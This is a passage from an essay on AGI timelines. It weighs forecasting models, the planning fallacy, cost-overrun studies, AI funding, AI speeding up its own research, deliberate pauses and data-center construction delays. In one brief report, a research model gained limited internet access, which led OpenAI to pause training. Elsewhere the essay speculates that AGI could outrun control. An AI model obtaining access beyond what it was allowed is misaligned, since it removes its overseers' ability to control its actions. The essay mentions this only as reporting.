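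Computing power matters more because it has grown so fast. Davidson assumed computing would become 100 times cheaper between 2020 and 2036. Spending on the largest training run would rise from about $4.6 million to $100 million on a cautious assumption, or $100 billion on an aggressive one. To compare this with ordinary research, Davidson treated one doubling of total research effort as worth about five doublings of computing power, and assumed effort in a typical field grows by 4.3 percent a year.

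By a rough conversion of those assumptions, each calendar year from 2020 to 2036 counts as about 2.3 years of ordinary research in the cautious case and 4.3 in the aggressive one, so the 16 years count as about 37 to 69. The 64 years up to 2020 also become about 190 years of failure, which limits the increase in the estimated chance of AGI. With a 1956 start, the chance of AGI by 2036 comes out at 7 percent in the cautious case and 13 percent in the aggressive one.

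The starting date also matters more in this version, because a late start excludes 190 years of failure instead of 64. Davidson gave late starts half the weight, which accounts for most of the rise from about 10 to 15 percent.

In 2023, Sam Altman said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, so spending reached the level that Davidson's cautious case assumed for 2036 about 13 years early. If trials are increases in computing power, many have happened sooner than that case allowed.

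A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to the model, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial" or give it a probability. The objection has some merit, since nobody in 1956 was running a yearly experiment that either produced AGI or didn't. Davidson also tried a model in which researchers must complete ten steps in order. Its chance of success starts much lower, but after about 50 years the two models' estimates are within a factor of about two of each other.

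The model's bigger limitation is that it leaves out evidence such as how close AI is to AGI. In 2021, Davidson thought this made its near-term probabilities of AGI too high, because AI was still so far off. AI is much more capable now, so the same omission probably makes them too low. Davidson always meant the overall estimate, an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 with a range from 1 to 18 percent, as a starting point for people to adjust with other evidence.

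### The dispute over LeCun's paper

In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, Bouchard (2025) put the chance of AGI within seven years below 0.1 percent. Bouchard argues that large language models won't get there and that a replacement, even if discovered soon, would almost certainly take more than seven years, counted from its conception, to become working AGI.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also doubts that language models will lead to AGI, replied that seven years is longer than it sounds. In 2018, large language models were the subject of a paper or two, and by 2025 they could solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Bouchard answered that the models still weren't AGI after those seven years, so their progress was fast but not fast enough.

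Bouchard then gave the example of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who published a plan for human-level AI called *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* in 2022. In 2024, LeCun said that carrying it out would take at least a decade and probably much more, which means at least 12 years from the paper's publication.

Byrnes objected to starting the count in 2022, because many obscure approaches have been under development for years or decades and the right one may already be among them. Byrnes agreed that getting from an approach's first obscure paper to superintelligence takes much longer than seven years. But for people preparing for AGI, the period that matters begins when the approach becomes impressive enough for outsiders to notice, and Byrnes guessed that two years or less would remain at that point.

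These positions are more compatible than they look. If someone published the right idea in 2015, outsiders noticed it in 2027 and it produced AGI in 2029, development would have taken 14 years and the public would have had two years' warning. Bouchard is right that research takes a long time, but that doesn't rule out AGI by 2032 unless we know that nobody has started yet. Byrnes's figure of two years is a guess that isn't based on a record of past cases.

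### Has a countdown begun?

OpenAI started a countdown for its own work on October 28, 2025, when it announced its goals of a research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman said, "We may totally fail at this goal," according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. When OpenAI reported meeting the first goal, it kept the date for the second, so the slip rate so far is 0.

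The intern goal is loosely defined. OpenAI's definition includes some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but it sets no required success rate and no limit on how much help the system may have. A system would arguably qualify whether it finished one such task in ten or nine in ten.

Judging by OpenAI's own figures, the assistant seems useful but uneven. In the six months before the announcement, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In November, OpenAI reported that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding for running models. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is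 Here* interprets the intern as a set of agents doing bounded work while people decide what needs doing.

The researcher goal is looser still, and descriptions of it differ. In 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* described it as a fully autonomous system that could run independent research projects. By September 2026, OpenAI was describing an automated researcher that "can work under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment. A system that ran long projects but needed a person to approve each stage might meet the second description but not the first. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reported that Altman had said OpenAI would define what a true automated researcher means rather than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. Kennedy's goal was much stricter, since anyone could tell whether astronauts had landed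 on the Moon and come back.

OpenAI is starting from a much stronger position than Reagan's Orient Express did. It has committed about $1.4 trillion to infrastructure, and its researchers use agents every day, so at least part of the technology already works in real research. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 workdays for each workday of human labor, though this ratio doesn't measure how many researchers they could replace. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning was a minimal share of the agents' output. An automated researcher would have to do much of that work itself, and it is unclear whether more training will be enough to make it capable of doing so.

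OpenAI may also stop the countdown on purpose. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that when the company announced the intern, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and mandatory safety rules. OpenAI had paused some training that summer and said it would slow or stop again if it couldn't make its systems safe enough.

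So a countdown has begun for one company's loosely defined goal, but not for AGI in general, which has no agreed definition and which no one has committed to delivering by a particular date. If the automated researcher arrives in March 2029, it will be a year late. The overrun ratio will be 1.4 if measured from the October 2025 announcement (41 months instead of 29), but less than 1.1 if measured from OpenAI's founding in December 2015.

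## Why do programs slip, and do the same causes act on AI?

The delay records are useful for AI forecasts only if the causes of those delays also affect AI development. Researchers disagree about the causes, with explanations ranging from ordinary optimism to lying.

### Honest optimism

People underestimate how long their own work will take even when they gain nothing by it. Buehler, Griffin and Ross tested this on Canadian university students in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). In the first of five studies, students finishing an honors thesis expected to hand it in after about 34 days on average, but took 55.5. The actual average was longer, because the 55.5 days leaves out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Fewer than half of the students finished even by the date they had predicted assuming everything went as badly as it possibly could.

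| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Overrun ratio | Finished by the predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honors thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 1.6 | 30% |
| School work planned for the coming week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 1.8 | 37% |
| Chores planned for the coming week | 5.0 | 9.2 | 1.8 | 43% |
| School project planned for the next two weeks | 6.0 | 7.1 | 1.2 | 44% |
| Computer assignment | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.2 | 29% |
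| Same, after recalling past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 1.2 | 38% |
| Same, after recalling them and applying them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 60% |
| Same, predicted by other students | 8.5 | 6.8 | 0.8 | 68% |

In one study, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish. About 71 percent of their thoughts were plans for getting the work done, 3 percent were about problems that might come up, and 1 percent were about problems they had had before. Reminding students of past assignments barely helped. The bias disappeared only when they also had to work out a date from their own history and write a plausible story in which they finished on that date. Their predictions were still no more accurate, with an average error of about two days, but they were now as likely to be too late as too early.

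The last row is the most relevant to AI. These students predicted when someone else would finish, and their predicted dates were too late, even though they had seen that person's own prediction.

A company that sets a date for its own product is like the thesis student. Someone entering a forecast on Metaculus has no plan to be optimistic about and is closer to the outside observer. The forecasters who underestimated AI's scores on the MATH test also erred in the same direction as the observers, though we can't infer why from an experiment with a one-hour computer assignment. *AI 2027* falls in between because its authors were outsiders but wrote a detailed story of how events would unfold, which is roughly what the optimistic students had in their heads. If AI is moving at 75 percent of the story's pace, 12 months of the story take 16 months, a ratio of 1.3. That is within the students'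 range, but the authors' median forecasts were later than the story, so they had already allowed for some of this delay.

### Dates chosen to win approval

A promoter may also give a low estimate on purpose. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the final costs of 258 transport projects with the estimates made at the decision to build. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86 percent of the projects. The average overrun was 45 percent for rail, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads.

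The paper argues that if the errors were honest, estimates would be too high about as often as too low, and the errors would shrink as forecasters gained experience. Nearly all of these estimates were too low, and they had not improved in 70 years. The paper concludes that the best explanation is lying to get projects approved, though it doesn't claim final proof. Its most direct evidence comes from earlier interviews by the researcher Wachs, in which American transit planners said they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors.

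A failure to learn from experience doesn't prove dishonesty. Buehler's students could describe their past assignments and then make an overly optimistic prediction minutes later. Choosing projects by their estimated cost can also produce overruns, even when the estimates are honest. Suppose three cities each plan a rail line that will really cost $1 billion, and their estimates are $0.8 billion, $1 billion and $1.2 billion. If the government funds the line with the lowest estimate, the project will run 25 percent over, although the estimates were right on average.

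Two academics in Australia, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, criticized the study in 2018. *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* (Forster, 2018) reports that they called "error or lie" a false choice, because projects often change between the first estimate and the opening. They also pointed to a study of 836 Australian projects, 66 percent of which met their budgets. Flyvbjerg answered that changes do happen, but that planners underestimate them in project after project.

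The dispute is partly about which budget to measure overruns from. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer the budget at contracting, which usually gives a smaller overrun. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, defend using the earlier budget because decision makers relied on it. They agree that the 258 projects were not a representative sample, but think the sample understates overruns. The critics seem right that the statistics can't separate lies from optimism or changed plans, but Flyvbjerg also seems right that someone approving a project needs to allow for all three.

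This evidence is about cost, but *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) extends the two explanations to time. The distinction matters because looking at similar past projects can help an honest planner but won't change a dishonest one's mind.

AI executives have some of the same incentives as rail promoters. An early date for powerful AI can help a company raise money and hire researchers. But a rail promoter needs approval only once, because a city can't easily stop a project after construction has begun. AI companies have to keep raising money from investors, who can try the products in the meantime. A company can also choose a target it privately expects to beat.

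Outside forecasters have no contract to win, but a startling date attracts readers. Skeptics have incentives too. A researcher with a rival approach may get funding more easily if today's methods look like a dead end, and a company that wants to avoid regulation benefits if dangerous AI seems remote. A forecaster's incentives are a reason to check the forecast more carefully, but we can't use them to work out how many years to add or subtract.

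### Immature technology and late integration

In its June 2026 report on waste in weapons programs, GAO blames the Pentagon for setting a program's cost, schedule and performance at the start, before it knows enough about the technology. The budget process encourages this, because officials have to secure money years ahead and spend it quickly or risk losing it to another program. The Navy, for example, exercised contract options worth over $3.4 billion to build six frigates before it had finished the basic design.

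GAO found that leading companies, by contrast, first build a *minimum viable product*, with just enough features for customers to find it worthwhile, and add the rest in later versions. They also reconsider the whole plan at least every six months.

Suppose a system needs ten components, each with an independent 90 percent chance of being ready on time. If the buyer accepts only the finished system, it has a 35 percent chance of being on time (0.9 to the tenth power). If the developer can release each component when it is ready, on average nine of the ten will be on time.

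AI companies mostly release a model, improve it and release another a few months later, and customers can keep using the old one if the new one is late. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2026) suggests that one-off designs and hasty decisions cause the most extreme cost overruns, and that building from repeated modules is a remedy.

However, a milestone such as Automated Coder is more like the finished system with ten components. A company can't do without its software engineers until AI can handle every important part of their job. OpenAI's agents, for example, are still much better at checking training runs than at complex coding. AI companies could release better models on schedule for years without reaching the milestone, because the models' weakest skill still wasn't good enough.

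### Money

The US fusion program depended on a single funder, Congress, and its budget fell by about 70 percent in real terms between 1984 and 1997. AI funding has grown instead. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) puts spending on NVIDIA's AI chips in 2024 at about $100 billion, and OpenAI alone has since committed about $1.4 trillion to infrastructure. AI companies also sell products during development, which the fusion laboratories never did.

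Competition also gives some protection against delay when the forecast is for when *anyone* reaches a milestone. If three companies each have a 50 percent chance of missing a date, and their problems are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is 12.5 percent. A program to build a single submarine doesn't have this protection. But the companies' problems are partly related, because they buy similar chips, use similar methods and depend on investors who read the same news, so the chance that all three miss the date is higher than 12.5 percent.

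Erdil's essay makes the best case for expecting growth in AI spending to slow. Americans earn roughly $7.4 trillion a year in jobs that can be done from home, and Erdil puts the worldwide figure at about $20 trillion. If AI could do all of that work, revenue might reach a similar level. If NVIDIA's revenue kept growing at its past percentage rate, it would get there in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 it had been growing by a roughly constant amount, about $20 billion in annualized terms each quarter, and at that rate it would take centuries.

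Erdil expected something in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30 percent each time revenue doubles. As a simplified example, suppose revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year.

| What happens to the growth rate | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| Stays the same | 7 years |
| Falls by 30 percent with each doubling | 26 years |
| Falls by half with each doubling | 127 years |

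The essay's precedent is the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year on average during the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. After the crash, growth slowed about tenfold, and inflation-adjusted revenue has since doubled at most twice. Erdil's median estimate for the time needed to automate all remote work was about 20 years, with a 30 percent chance of ten years or less.

The essay also argues that AI will need far more computing power. Erdil assumes that AI must compute at least as much as the brains of the people it replaces. At the end of 2024, all of NVIDIA's data center chips could do about 4 × 10²¹ operations per second, while all human brains might do around 10²⁵. Closing that gap takes a 2,500-fold increase, which would be very hard to reach if investment stalled.

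Evidence since then has gone somewhat against the essay. Revenue at the leading AI companies in 2025 was almost twice what forecasters had expected, and by November 2026 Erdil's own median for full automation was 2040. But the internet precedent is still a warning, because ten years of doubling didn't prevent that slowdown.

If AI investment did stop growing, progress would probably slow but not stop. In recent years effective compute has grown about 10.7-fold per year, of which better software contributed about threefold. Suppose a milestone needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. Reaching it would take 2.9 years at the full rate and 6.3 years with software progress alone, an overrun ratio of about 2.2. The delay may be even longer, since researchers need computing power to find and test better software. A funding cut like the one in fusion would slow progress more than a plateau would,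 though companies would still have the chips they had already bought.

### Changing requirements

Customers often change what they want after work has begun. Planners of the Los Angeles Blue Line, a light rail line, added safer street crossings, better sidewalks and new fences, which raised the cost substantially. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui would count these additions as a change to the project. But Flyvbjerg and colleagues had already argued that promoters sometimes leave out such items at first, knowing they will have to add them later.

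The definition of human-level AI changes too, but a harder definition doesn't necessarily give researchers more to do, whereas workers have to build the better crossings a city asks for. Suppose AI is on course to match typical office workers in 2027 and the best experts in 2032. If a forecaster defines AGI as the first milestone when forecasting in 2024, and as the second when forecasting in 2026, the predicted date will move by five years in two. That is a slip rate of 2.5, even though AI is exactly on schedule.

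Definitions can also get easier to meet. OpenAI first described its automated researcher as a fully autonomous system, and a year later as one that could work under human supervision. A looser definition can let a company meet an announced goal on time without the original capability. Either way, the remedy is to write the definition down and keep it fixed, since adding a standard delay won't correct for a changed definition.

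The one real parallel is that AI developers, like the builders in Los Angeles, may have to do extra work. Employers may find that an AI that passes their tests still can't do the job, and ask for greater accuracy, better security or a record of how it reached its decisions.

### Steps that nobody can list

An engineer with a complete list of tasks can still underestimate how long each one will take. Nobody has a complete list for AGI, but skeptics often name three things that may be missing.

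The first is data. People often learn from a few examples, while AI systems may need thousands. AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, learned from 971,000 human games and then practiced against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A game can be replayed that often, but a company can't rerun a merger or a clinical trial thousands of times. Lifland suspects that accounting for data limits would lengthen the AI Futures Project's forecasts a bit.

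Poor reliability is another cause of delay. If an AI gets each step of a task right 99 percent of the time, and one mistake ruins the result, it will complete a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it will succeed about 90 percent of the time. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that if AI disappointed economically, the most likely reason would be unreliability. He compared AI with self-driving cars that seem able to do everything but still have a long way to go.

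AI systems also don't learn on the job the way people do. A model normally stops learning when its training ends, so after a month at a company it knows only what someone has given it to read, while a new employee would have learned a great deal. Developers can give a model notes or train it again, but it isn't clear whether that will be enough.

OpenAI reported that its agents completed an estimated 23 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in March 2026 and 46 percent by October. The failure rate fell from 77 to 54 percent, or by about 30 percent in seven months. If it kept falling at that rate, agents would reach 90 percent success in a little under three years and 99 percent in about six and a half. Two measurements are a poor basis for a trend, and researchers may well have been giving the agents harder tasks by October, which would mean the real improvement was faster.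 But the example shows how success rates can rise quickly to about half and still take years to reach high reliability.

A list of missing pieces can also be too long. Such lists often include planning a task with many nested steps as an unsolved problem, yet agents now finish nearly half of these research tasks on their own. Unknown steps are a reason to widen a forecast in both directions and probably to move the median somewhat later, since a forgotten step adds time, while an unnecessary one saves only the time allowed for it.

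### AI that speeds up its own development

AI can help researchers build better AI. The delay records for ships and spacecraft don't reflect this effect, because a half-built submarine can't help engineers design the rest of it.

OpenAI's researchers use AI heavily. The median researcher used $2,400 worth per day at list prices, which would be $600,000 over a 250-day working year, and Udinmwen reports that some used up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI still says that "humans are still central to AI development."

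Google DeepMind has reported a smaller effect. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the lab said in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress. Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the lab credited that to more computing power and investment in its organization.

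These reports are compatible because OpenAI's figure is for individual tasks and Google DeepMind's is for overall progress. Under *Amdahl's law*, speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part took. Suppose two-to-four-hour tasks made up all of a researcher's work and agents did 46 percent of it instantly. The rest would take 54 percent of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.85. If waiting for experiments to run also took up half of every project, the speed-up would fall to 1.3. Checking the agents' work and cleaning up after their failures would reduce it further.

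AI could also be contributing to progress even if the trend is steady. If research became hard enough to slow progress by 20 percent, a 1.25-fold speed-up from AI would exactly offset the slowdown.

Google DeepMind's account has since changed. On November 29 its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building new models a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The lab may have seen a real change since October's measurement, or Kavukcuoglu may have been describing help that didn't show up in the index. The measurement is better evidence than an executive's remark in an interview, but it is older, and AI tools improved quickly in 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical pace, which points toward a real speed-up at least at one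 company.

Erdil doubts that this can turn into an explosion in which software alone makes AI improve ten times as fast. Researchers also need real-world data and computing power for experiments, and a million simulated researchers in one data center would soon run short of both. Erdil called these arguments "not very strong" and gave such an explosion about a 10 percent chance within a decade.

Smaller speed-ups matter too. If AI research would otherwise take six years to reach a milestone, a steady 1.5-fold speed-up cuts that to four. But forecasters should avoid counting AI's help twice. A trend measured in 2026 already includes whatever AI contributed that year, so only a further increase in its contribution would bring the date forward.

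### Waiting on purpose

Developers may also slow down because they worry about what they are building. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The two pauses totaled less than a month and did not stop all of the company's work.

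OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited about a month longer, but the shelved model already existed. A decision like this affects forecasts of what the public can use, but not forecasts of what AI can do. Automated Coder, for example, will have arrived once a company has AI that can replace its engineers, even if the company considers it too dangerous to sell.

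In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law under which a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a company that makes such a model every six months did nothing during the wait, each generation would take eight or nine months instead, or 1.3 to 1.5 times as long. The actual delay would be shorter because people and older models could keep working. The proposal would also let the government block risky training, which could cause a delay of any length.

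An AI company might pause because its model proved too capable, and ordinary programs offer few good parallels. NASA stopped crewed Apollo flights for about 20 months after the 1967 fire, but it was fixing a spacecraft that had failed. A pause also depends on rivals, since a company that waits alone may lose its lead, and the date when *anyone* reaches the milestone would then hardly move.

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has left deliberate slowdowns out of its forecasts. Before then, its documents implied that the dates allowed for such slowdowns, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about them, and some had assumed there would be none. They now assume the fastest technically feasible path because they think that is more informative than guessing how likely each possible slowdown is. Politics could cause more delay than any technical problem, and we can't estimate how much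 from records of late warships.

### Is AGI at least as far away as fusion power?

The forum post *AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion* describes fusion and then AGI without naming either. In the first description, scientists fully understand the physical laws, agree that an existing blueprint will work, and have tens of billions of dollars to build it. In the second, there is no agreed theory, most people think the existing blueprints will fail at any scale, and the largest projects cost tens of millions of dollars. A reader would naturally expect the first technology to arrive sooner.

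The premise about theory is still largely true. Physicists know the laws behind fusion, and the post's author says in a reply that AGI has nothing comparable to E = mc². But knowing those laws didn't let physicists predict how a hot plasma would behave, and scientists at the National Ignition Facility took 13 years after finishing the machine to achieve ignition. And AI developers have made a lot of progress without a complete theory of intelligence.

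The claim about fusion's blueprint was too broad. One reader objected that scientists don't agree that tokamaks will ever provide useful energy. The author answered that about 99 percent of people who had studied the matter would expect a tokamak to release more energy than it consumes. Both could be right, because a machine can release more energy than it consumes and still be useless as a power station. The post's conclusion is about commercial fusion, so it depends on the stronger claim that tokamaks will provide useful energy.

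The premise that most people expect AI's blueprints to fail is weaker than it was. In April 2025, Erdil wrote that most people in AI expected remote work to be automated in much less than 20 years. Some prominent researchers, including Yann LeCun, still think language models are the wrong approach, but the field is divided on this.

The premise about money is out of date. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4 alone. In 2024, buyers spent $100 billion on NVIDIA's chips, about 16 times what private fusion companies had raised in total by 2023. Even when the post appeared, a reader pointed out that ITER should be compared with everyone's total spending on AI hardware over many years, not with the cost of training one model.

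The conclusion wouldn't follow even if all the premises were true, because a well-understood project can still lose its funding or purpose, and a poorly understood one can succeed sooner than anyone expected. Another reader gave the example of the Breitspurbahn, a railway with tracks three meters apart that Hitler planned to build across Europe. It needed no dramatic new technology but never opened, while people have since landed on the Moon and carry smartphones.

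One reply suggested that the post should have compared AGI to uncontrolled fusion, which has worked since the first hydrogen bombs, rather than controlled fusion, which is hard. Like the bomb, AGI might keep going by itself once someone achieves it. If so, the capability could arrive well before anyone can control it, and companies that insist on control would have to wait longer before releasing it. OpenAI was already in a mild version of that position in September, with a finished model it wasn't willing to release.

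## How much of AI progress depends on construction that can run late?

AI runs on chips in data centers, which have contractors, permits and delivery dates, unlike the research steps left before AGI. The delay records therefore apply more directly to data centers than to anything else in AI.

Chip plants make processors and memory, which other factories assemble into servers. Meanwhile, a developer clears land, builds a data center and arranges its electricity. Once the building, power and servers are ready, a company can start training a model, which often takes months more.

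Much of this work happens in parallel, so delays don't simply add up. Suppose a site needs 20 months for the building, 22 for the chips and 30 for a grid connection. The site can still open after 30 months if the chips are six months late, but a six-month delay to the grid connection pushes the opening to 36 months.

### Five sites that were due to reach a gigawatt

In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast when five American data centers already under construction would each pass one gigawatt of total power, enough for around a million homes. The research group made these forecasts as an outsider, using satellite images, permits and company statements.

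| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | January 2026 | Reached about March | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Reached between early April and mid-June | 2 to 4 months |
| Microsoft Fayetteville | March 2026, barely | 0.8 to 0.9 GW in late November | At least 8 months |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 0.8 to 0.9 GW in late November | At least 6 months |
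| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | Reached about November | 4 months |

The outcomes are approximate. Epoch AI's later figures are for *IT power*, which covers the computing hardware but not the cooling. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, total power is usually 1.2 to 1.4 times IT power, and about 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

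All five sites missed their dates, but the two longest delays, at the Microsoft and Meta sites, are the least certain. Epoch AI had expected the Microsoft site to reach only about one gigawatt. Its *Changelog* reports that in April 2026 it stopped counting six of Meta's buildings after learning that it had mistaken them for AI buildings. For the other three sites, the overrun ratios measured from the start of construction are about 1.1 for New Carlisle and Abilene and at most 1.3 for Colossus 2.

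Colossus 2 is a data center in Memphis owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company xAI. In January 2026, Musk called it the first gigawatt training cluster and said it would reach 1.5 gigawatts in April, Teslarati reported. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the site had only 239 megawatts of IT power that January, or about a third of a gigawatt in total. Epoch AI put it at 1,246 megawatts of IT power by late November, the most of any known AI data center. The site reached 1.5 gigawatts about two to seven months late if Musk meant total power, and still hasn't reached it if he meant IT power. Even so, it passed a gigawatt of total power within 16 months after construction began, which is extremely fast.

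Crusoe (2025), the developer of the Abilene site, expected to power up the first two buildings in the first half of 2025 and complete the other six in mid-2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the first building was fully running in September 2025, the second in December, and the last two around November 1, 2026. On these estimates, the first phase was about six months late and the second about four, though this may overstate the delays because a building can have power before all its chips are running. In September, Oracle, which owns the chips, confirmed that it had delivered six of the eight buildings but gave no date for the other two.

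### The other Stargate sites

Abilene, the first of seven American sites in Stargate, was the only one operating in April 2026. Stargate is the $500 billion project of OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projected that five of the other six sites would be complete in the last quarter of 2028 and gave no date for the sixth, in Ohio. The most advanced of these six is in Shackelford County, Texas. Its first building was due for handover in late 2026, and Epoch AI found no computing capacity running at the site in July.

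The New Mexico site has the worst reported delay. Its public schedule had construction starting in late 2025 and operations a year later. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traces the delay to the site's power supply. The site needs its own gas-fired power, and state regulators postponed their decision on the turbines after receiving about 7,155 public comments. Oracle switched to fuel cells, which pollute less but still need gas. The state had already refused in March to let the gas pipeline cross state land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the route.

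Knuhtsen and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis now expect first power in 2029. If they are right, a one-year plan will have taken more than three years, a ratio at least as bad as OCX's. But Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027. Jeong (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports for the Korean news site iNews24 that Oracle warned its partners in September of a possible delay to the power supply but kept its opening date.

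Plans can also grow. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reports that SpaceX raised its target for new capacity in 2027 from 10 gigawatts to about 13. It identifies sites for more than nine gigawatts, of which 3.6 were under construction. SpaceX could miss the new target and still build more than it originally planned.

### Are half of all data centers late?

The widely repeated claim that half of the data centers due in 2026 are late comes from the data firm Sightline Climate. E&E News' *Data center construction delays grow* reports that the firm counted 140 projects due that year, with a combined demand of 16 gigawatts, and expected 30 to 50 percent of them to slip to 2027 or later. In 2025, developers failed to complete 26 percent of the projects they had planned for the year. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that up to 11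 gigawatts of the 2026 capacity showed no sign of construction in February. A typical build takes 12 to 18 months, so most of that capacity had little chance of opening on time.

Knuhtsen and colleagues object that many of these projects were never realistic, because their developers had no financing, no grid agreement and no equipment on order. Their forecast of what the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1 percent in six months. SemiAnalysis sells that forecast, so it has a financial interest in the argument. A stable forecast doesn't show that projects are on time, since the forecasters may have allowed for delays from the start.

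The two accounts are fairly easy to reconcile. Sightline's analyst told Latitude Media that delays were worst among smaller and newer developers, and Knuhtsen and colleagues describe an example. DataOne, which had never built a data center in the United States, planned to finish a 50-megawatt building in New Jersey in four months. It took 10 or 11 months, about 2.6 times as long as planned, which was still fast by the industry's standards. A forecaster interested in the leading AI companies should probably give more weight to the delays of a few months at the largest sites than to Sightline's count.

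Ansar, Lezak and Wolf (2026), in *The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout*, found that delivered capacity in 2024 was 58 percent of what was expected in the main North American markets and 38 percent in the Asia-Pacific region. But the North American figure compares capacity that opened during the year with capacity under construction, some of which was probably due later. For 2026, they cite Sightline's estimate. The Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) is an announcement of their paper, not a second count. Tom's Hardware reports separate evidence from the satellite analysts at SynMax, who saw signs of possible delay at about 40 percent of AI sites, though OpenAI said its own construction was on schedule.

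### Electricity, chips and voters

Getting electricity is often the slowest part of building a data center. Ansar and colleagues report that developers can build a data center in 18 to 24 months, but wait two to three years for electrical transformers that once took weeks to get, and up to seven years for a grid connection in northern Virginia. New power stations in the United States took more than four years on average to go from requesting a grid connection to operating.

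At least three of the Stargate sites avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating power from gas on site. But they then have to wait for turbines, which can take several years to arrive. One application for the New Mexico site listed 34 turbines of two different models, "depending on availability for purchase."

Chip plants have a mixed record of opening on time. In 2020 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC planned to start production in Arizona in 2024. In 2023 it postponed the start to 2025, but it began volume production in late 2024. In 2022 Intel announced a plant in Ohio that would start production in 2025, and by early 2025 it had moved the opening to 2030 or 2031. Intel's weak finances had much to do with the delay, which had little effect on AI because TSMC makes most of the leading AI processors.

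Memory is now scarce as well. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC expects shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14 percent in 2026. So far, phone and PC makers seem to be losing supply to AI companies, which are willing to pay more. The shortage makes AI servers more expensive, but it isn't evidence that new data centers are empty for lack of memory.

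Voter opposition is more likely to affect later sites. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Knuhtsen and colleagues had found in June that most bans covered places where nobody was building much. But they wrote before the vote, and their account of New Mexico shows that opposition can also delay a well-funded project.

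### What a steady delay does to computing power

Suppose AI companies plan for their computing power to grow 2.5-fold per year. That is about the rate at which sales of AI computing power have grown since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026). Each new site should take two years but takes 30 percent longer, so it opens 0.6 years late. On any date, the companies have the computing power they had planned to have 0.6 years earlier:

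actual computing power = planned computing power / 2.5^0.6 ≈ planned computing power / 1.7

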